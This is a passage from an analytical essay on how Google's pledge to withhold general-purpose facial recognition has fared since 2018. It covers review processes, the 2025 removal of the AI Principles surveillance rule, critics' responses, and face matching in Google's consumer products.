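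The Intercept asked Google how this fitted with its ban on using Photos to promote activities that cause "serious and immediate harm to people". Joshua Cruz, a spokesperson, declined to answer. He said only that Photos was a free product that grouped similar faces so users could label them, and that it "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs".

That is accurate, but it leaves out that an intelligence unit with labelled photographs of the people it wants needs little more than software that groups similar faces. Google Photos is a consumer app outside Google Cloud, so its use in Gaza could not break the pledge as Walker worded it. But it let officers choose whom to search for and why, and Google Cloud had cited the risk of abuse as a reason not to sell tools for that kind of use.

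## What Google has said about facial recognition since

Google restated its decision to withhold general-purpose facial recognition in 2021, 2022 and 2023. It does not appear to have announced since then that it has ended the policy or settled the questions on which the pledge depended. But in February 2025 it removed from its AI Principles a rule against some kinds of surveillance, a rule it had earlier cited as a reason for caution.

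### The general policy of 2019

Google set out its general policy in *Our approach to facial recognition*, which it published in 2019, according to its case study *Nest Hub Max*. Under the policy, face-related technology needs to be fair and to protect people's privacy, and it "should not be used in surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms". Google wrote that this was why it had been "so cautious" about putting face recognition in its products or offering it "as services for others to use".

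On this page, Google presented itself as careful but did not mention the December 2018 decision or say that its cloud business was withholding anything. Caution is weaker than the pledge because it does not rule out any particular product.

Google used much of the page to distinguish facial recognition from detection and from clustering, which groups similar faces without identifying the people. It also contrasted authentication, its word for verification, with "mass identification", which picks people out of a database, perhaps without their explicit consent. It supported regulation, provided the rules recognised these differences and encouraged innovation.

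Google also listed five things to consider in any face-related product:

- its intended use
- notice, consent and control
- how it collects, stores and shares data
- the design and performance of the model
- the user interface

Each comes with questions for the product team, such as how many people to test a product on before launch. The answers depend on the product. Google thought, for example, that unlocking a phone should require higher accuracy than matching selfies to museum portraits.

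This is the closest Google has come to publishing the "technology and policy questions" in Walker's pledge. If these are the questions he meant, Google Cloud could never answer them once and for all, only for one product at a time, as it did with Celebrity Recognition.

In 2019 Google announced an eight-person outside council to give it regular advice on applying its AI Principles to difficult technologies, including facial recognition. It cancelled the council just over a week later, according to Biometric Update's *Google cancels AI ethics council plans following controversy*. More than 2,300 people had signed a petition over the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google still hired consultants such as BSR for particular projects, but its own staff decided what to do with their advice.

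### How Google made the decision

In September 2020 Frey, a director in Google Cloud's AI business, described how Google Cloud reviewed its work, with one process for the AI products it built and another for early-stage deals for custom systems. After a product review, Google could narrow the product, add guidance or contract terms, or drop it. She gave Celebrity Recognition as an example of a product Google had narrowed. She explained the reasoning behind the pledge but did not repeat the pledge.

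Frey also wrote that Google had no checklist for these reviews, because the right answer depended on the combination of technology, data and use. She had tried to write one and concluded it was impossible. Google also did not intend to be open about every decision, partly to protect confidentiality. This suggests that Google had no fixed test for when it had worked through the questions on which its pledge depended, and that it might not tell the public if it decided it had.

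According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), product reviewers at Google Cloud, which would have sold the technology, proposed not offering general-purpose facial recognition APIs until they had worked through the questions. The company's council of senior executives agreed in 2018. Google wrote that it made this decision "despite potential business opportunities", which fits its earlier statement that customers in several industries had asked for the technology.

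The council also advised Google Cloud to concentrate on narrow products. Google's 2020 update did not explain how its decision to sell some facial recognition related to the pledge, but in 2021 Google presented the two as parts of one decision. The 2021 account adds to the evidence for the narrow reading of "general-purpose", though it too came after the launch of Celebrity Recognition.

The same update describes a similar case. In 2019, Google Cloud's reviewers rejected a product that would judge whether people were creditworthy, because it might be unfair to women or to people of some races. They reconsidered in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion. After turning down many custom projects of this kind, Google Cloud paused them altogether. It does not appear to have published a similar re-evaluation of general-purpose facial recognition. The credit policy was also broader because it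 covered custom systems, which the facial recognition pledge did not mention.

Google seems to have treated its facial recognition policy as a guide for later decisions. In a one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, it compared its reviews to case law and cited its approach to facial recognition as an example of a precedent. Reviewers could presumably depart from a precedent for a good enough reason.

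### The account Google gave the White House

Google gave its fullest explanation in its *Response to Request for Information* (January 2022) to the White House science office, which had asked about biometric technologies. Google said it had commissioned BSR in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of facial recognition. The assessment included a review of existing research and consultations with independent experts and people the technology might affect. Google saw benefits in some specific applications, including for its own business. But it "ultimately determined" that it would not offer general-purpose facial recognition APIs before working through the questions the technology raised, and told its product teams to concentrate on narrow solutions.

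BSR's only public assessment of facial recognition for Google appears to be the October 2019 summary, which covers just Celebrity Recognition. That summary and the 2018 assessment Google described may belong to a single project that began in 2018 and ended in 2019. However, Google said the 2018 assessment covered facial recognition technologies in general, and the order of events in its account implies that BSR's work informed the pledge. If there was a separate assessment, it would probably be the best evidence of which questions worried Google at the time.

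In this response Google repeated the pledge, including its condition. But it described the decision in the past tense and did not say which questions it had worked through in the three years since the pledge.

The response also suggests that Google would not count verification, where a service checks one claimed identity, as general-purpose facial recognition, though Google did not say so. Walker's wording had left this unclear. In the response, Google named facial recognition as an identification technology that could be used for mass surveillance. It discussed authentication separately, mostly in terms of convenience and security.

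Google's treatment of clustering is less convincing. The company classed face grouping in Google Photos among the applications that do not identify individuals and often carry less risk, but Israeli officers later reportedly used the feature to identify people in Gaza.

### Defining unacceptable surveillance

Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* described a trial framework for deciding which surveillance violated international norms, a question the company's AI Principles had left open. The framework, which drew on research with BSR, required at a minimum that any surveillance meet four human rights tests: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Reviewers were to consider first how a customer would use the technology, then who the customer was, and then what safeguards could reduce the harm. One suggested safeguard was a contract term requiring customers to blur faces.

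The framework was real progress on one of the policy questions that facial recognition raises, because Google could have used it to treat a film archive differently from a secret police force, even if both wanted the same software. But Google illustrated it with Dynamic World, a set of land-use maps made from satellite images, which is a much easier case than a police force that wants to search for faces. Google also acknowledged that countries often disagree about what counts as surveillance, and that governments sometimes look to companies to set precedents.

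The latest restatement of the pledge seems to be from May 2023, when James Manyika, a senior Google executive, spoke at the company's annual developer conference. According to Grauschopf's *How Google Is Addressing AI Ethics*, he said Google had decided against releasing a general-purpose facial recognition API because it did not think there were enough safeguards. Grauschopf's wording implies that Google had already built the API, which would be significant. But her article is a second-hand summary that also gets the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's first name wrong, so it is weak evidence that Google had built it.

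The surveillance rule was still in place at the end of that year. In its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023*, Google reported more than 500 reviews, mostly of generative AI, and named "surveillance and/or biometrics" among the areas that received particular attention.

### The February 2025 revision

The AI Principles included a list of four kinds of technology that Google would not design or deploy, and the surveillance rule was the third item. Google had warned beneath the list that it might evolve, and the company removed the whole list on 4 February 2025.

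The new version, *Our AI Principles*, has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Surveillance does not appear under any of them. The closest replacement is a commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" that align with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google also promises to promote privacy and security.

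The new text replaces a ban on a category of technology with a commitment to a process. Under the old rule, if a government asked for a system to identify people at protests and a reviewer concluded that this violated international norms, the reviewer had to reject it, however much the contract was worth. Now the reviewer has to judge whether the overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. The reviewer might well still reject the project, but the government's security arguments would count in favour of it.

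Google explained the change in *Responsible AI*. It argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use, and that bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had since published common frameworks. It also pointed to global competition over AI and wrote that democracies should lead. It called for companies and governments that share their values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

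Common frameworks are a poor reason to drop this particular rule, which already relied on international norms rather than Google's own. Competition and national security explain the change better, because both are reasons to do more work for governments, including work the old rule might have blocked.

Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International said the change allowed Google to sell products that power mass surveillance, and called for binding laws to replace self-regulation (*Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025)). *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC objected to the vague language. Human Rights Watch, quoted in Data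 Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, called the shift from refusing to build AI for weapons to supporting national security "stark".

The critics were right that Google had given up a clear commitment. It is harder to tell how much the rule had restrained Google. The rule was in force when Google took on Project Nimbus, and Google apparently did not think it applied to customers' general use of its cloud. The rule may have been useful mainly because employees and campaigners could quote it back at the company.

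The revision did not revoke the pledge, which was a separate decision about one type of product, and Google's announcement did not mention facial recognition. But Google had reached that decision by reviewing the product against the AI Principles, and it had cited the surveillance norm to explain its caution. If a general-purpose facial recognition API were proposed today, opponents inside Google would have one less rule to cite.

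As of July 2026, Google's page on facial recognition also still included the line about surveillance and referred to the AI Principles, which had dropped that rule 17 months earlier. So the company still says publicly that nobody should use face recognition for such surveillance, which is weaker than a promise not to build the technology.

In *Responsible AI*, Google added that it would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on "general purpose, widely-available technology". It did not say which would get more scrutiny. In 2018 Google had withheld facial recognition because it was general-purpose. By 2025 a Google executive was defending the company's part in the border towers project by saying that its products were off-the-shelf.

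### Face recognition in Google's own products

Google has continued to use face recognition in consumer products. The Nest Hub Max, a smart display, can recognise members of a household and show each their own calendar. This feature, Face Match, is off until a user turns it on. Google says that the device does the matching itself and sends the company no video or images after set-up. Google also tested the feature for bias by gender and skin tone.

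Nest cameras still recognise visitors whom the owner has labelled. The visitors do not have to agree, so consent is weaker than with Face Match, where each person enrols their own face.

Google's YouTube has developed a tool to help video creators find unauthorised or AI-made copies of themselves. It needs a reference image of the creator, which it presumably compares with faces in other people's videos. Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used in AI* (2025) reports that experts said Google's privacy policy would allow the company to train AI models on creators' biometrics, while YouTube said it had never done so with data collected for this tool.

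In July 2026 Google began letting people recover their accounts with a selfie video. The user records their face from several angles, and Google compares later selfies with the stored video (SiliconANGLE's *Google rolls out selfie video sign-in for account recovery* (2026)). By September Google was promoting the feature on its home page, according to Landymore's *Google Now Asking For Users' Video Selfies to Verify Their Identities* (2026). Google also uses the videos to check whether people are old enough for certain services. Users can choose to let Google use their videos to improve its facial recognition.

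None of these products breaks the pledge, which covered only Google Cloud APIs. They also give users much less freedom than a general-purpose service would. A creator can search YouTube for their own face, for example, but a stalker is not supposed to be able to search for someone else's.

The selfie feature shows that Google trusts its face matching enough to let people use it to get into their accounts. But this is verification, which is easier than searching a large database because each additional face in the database adds another chance of a false match.
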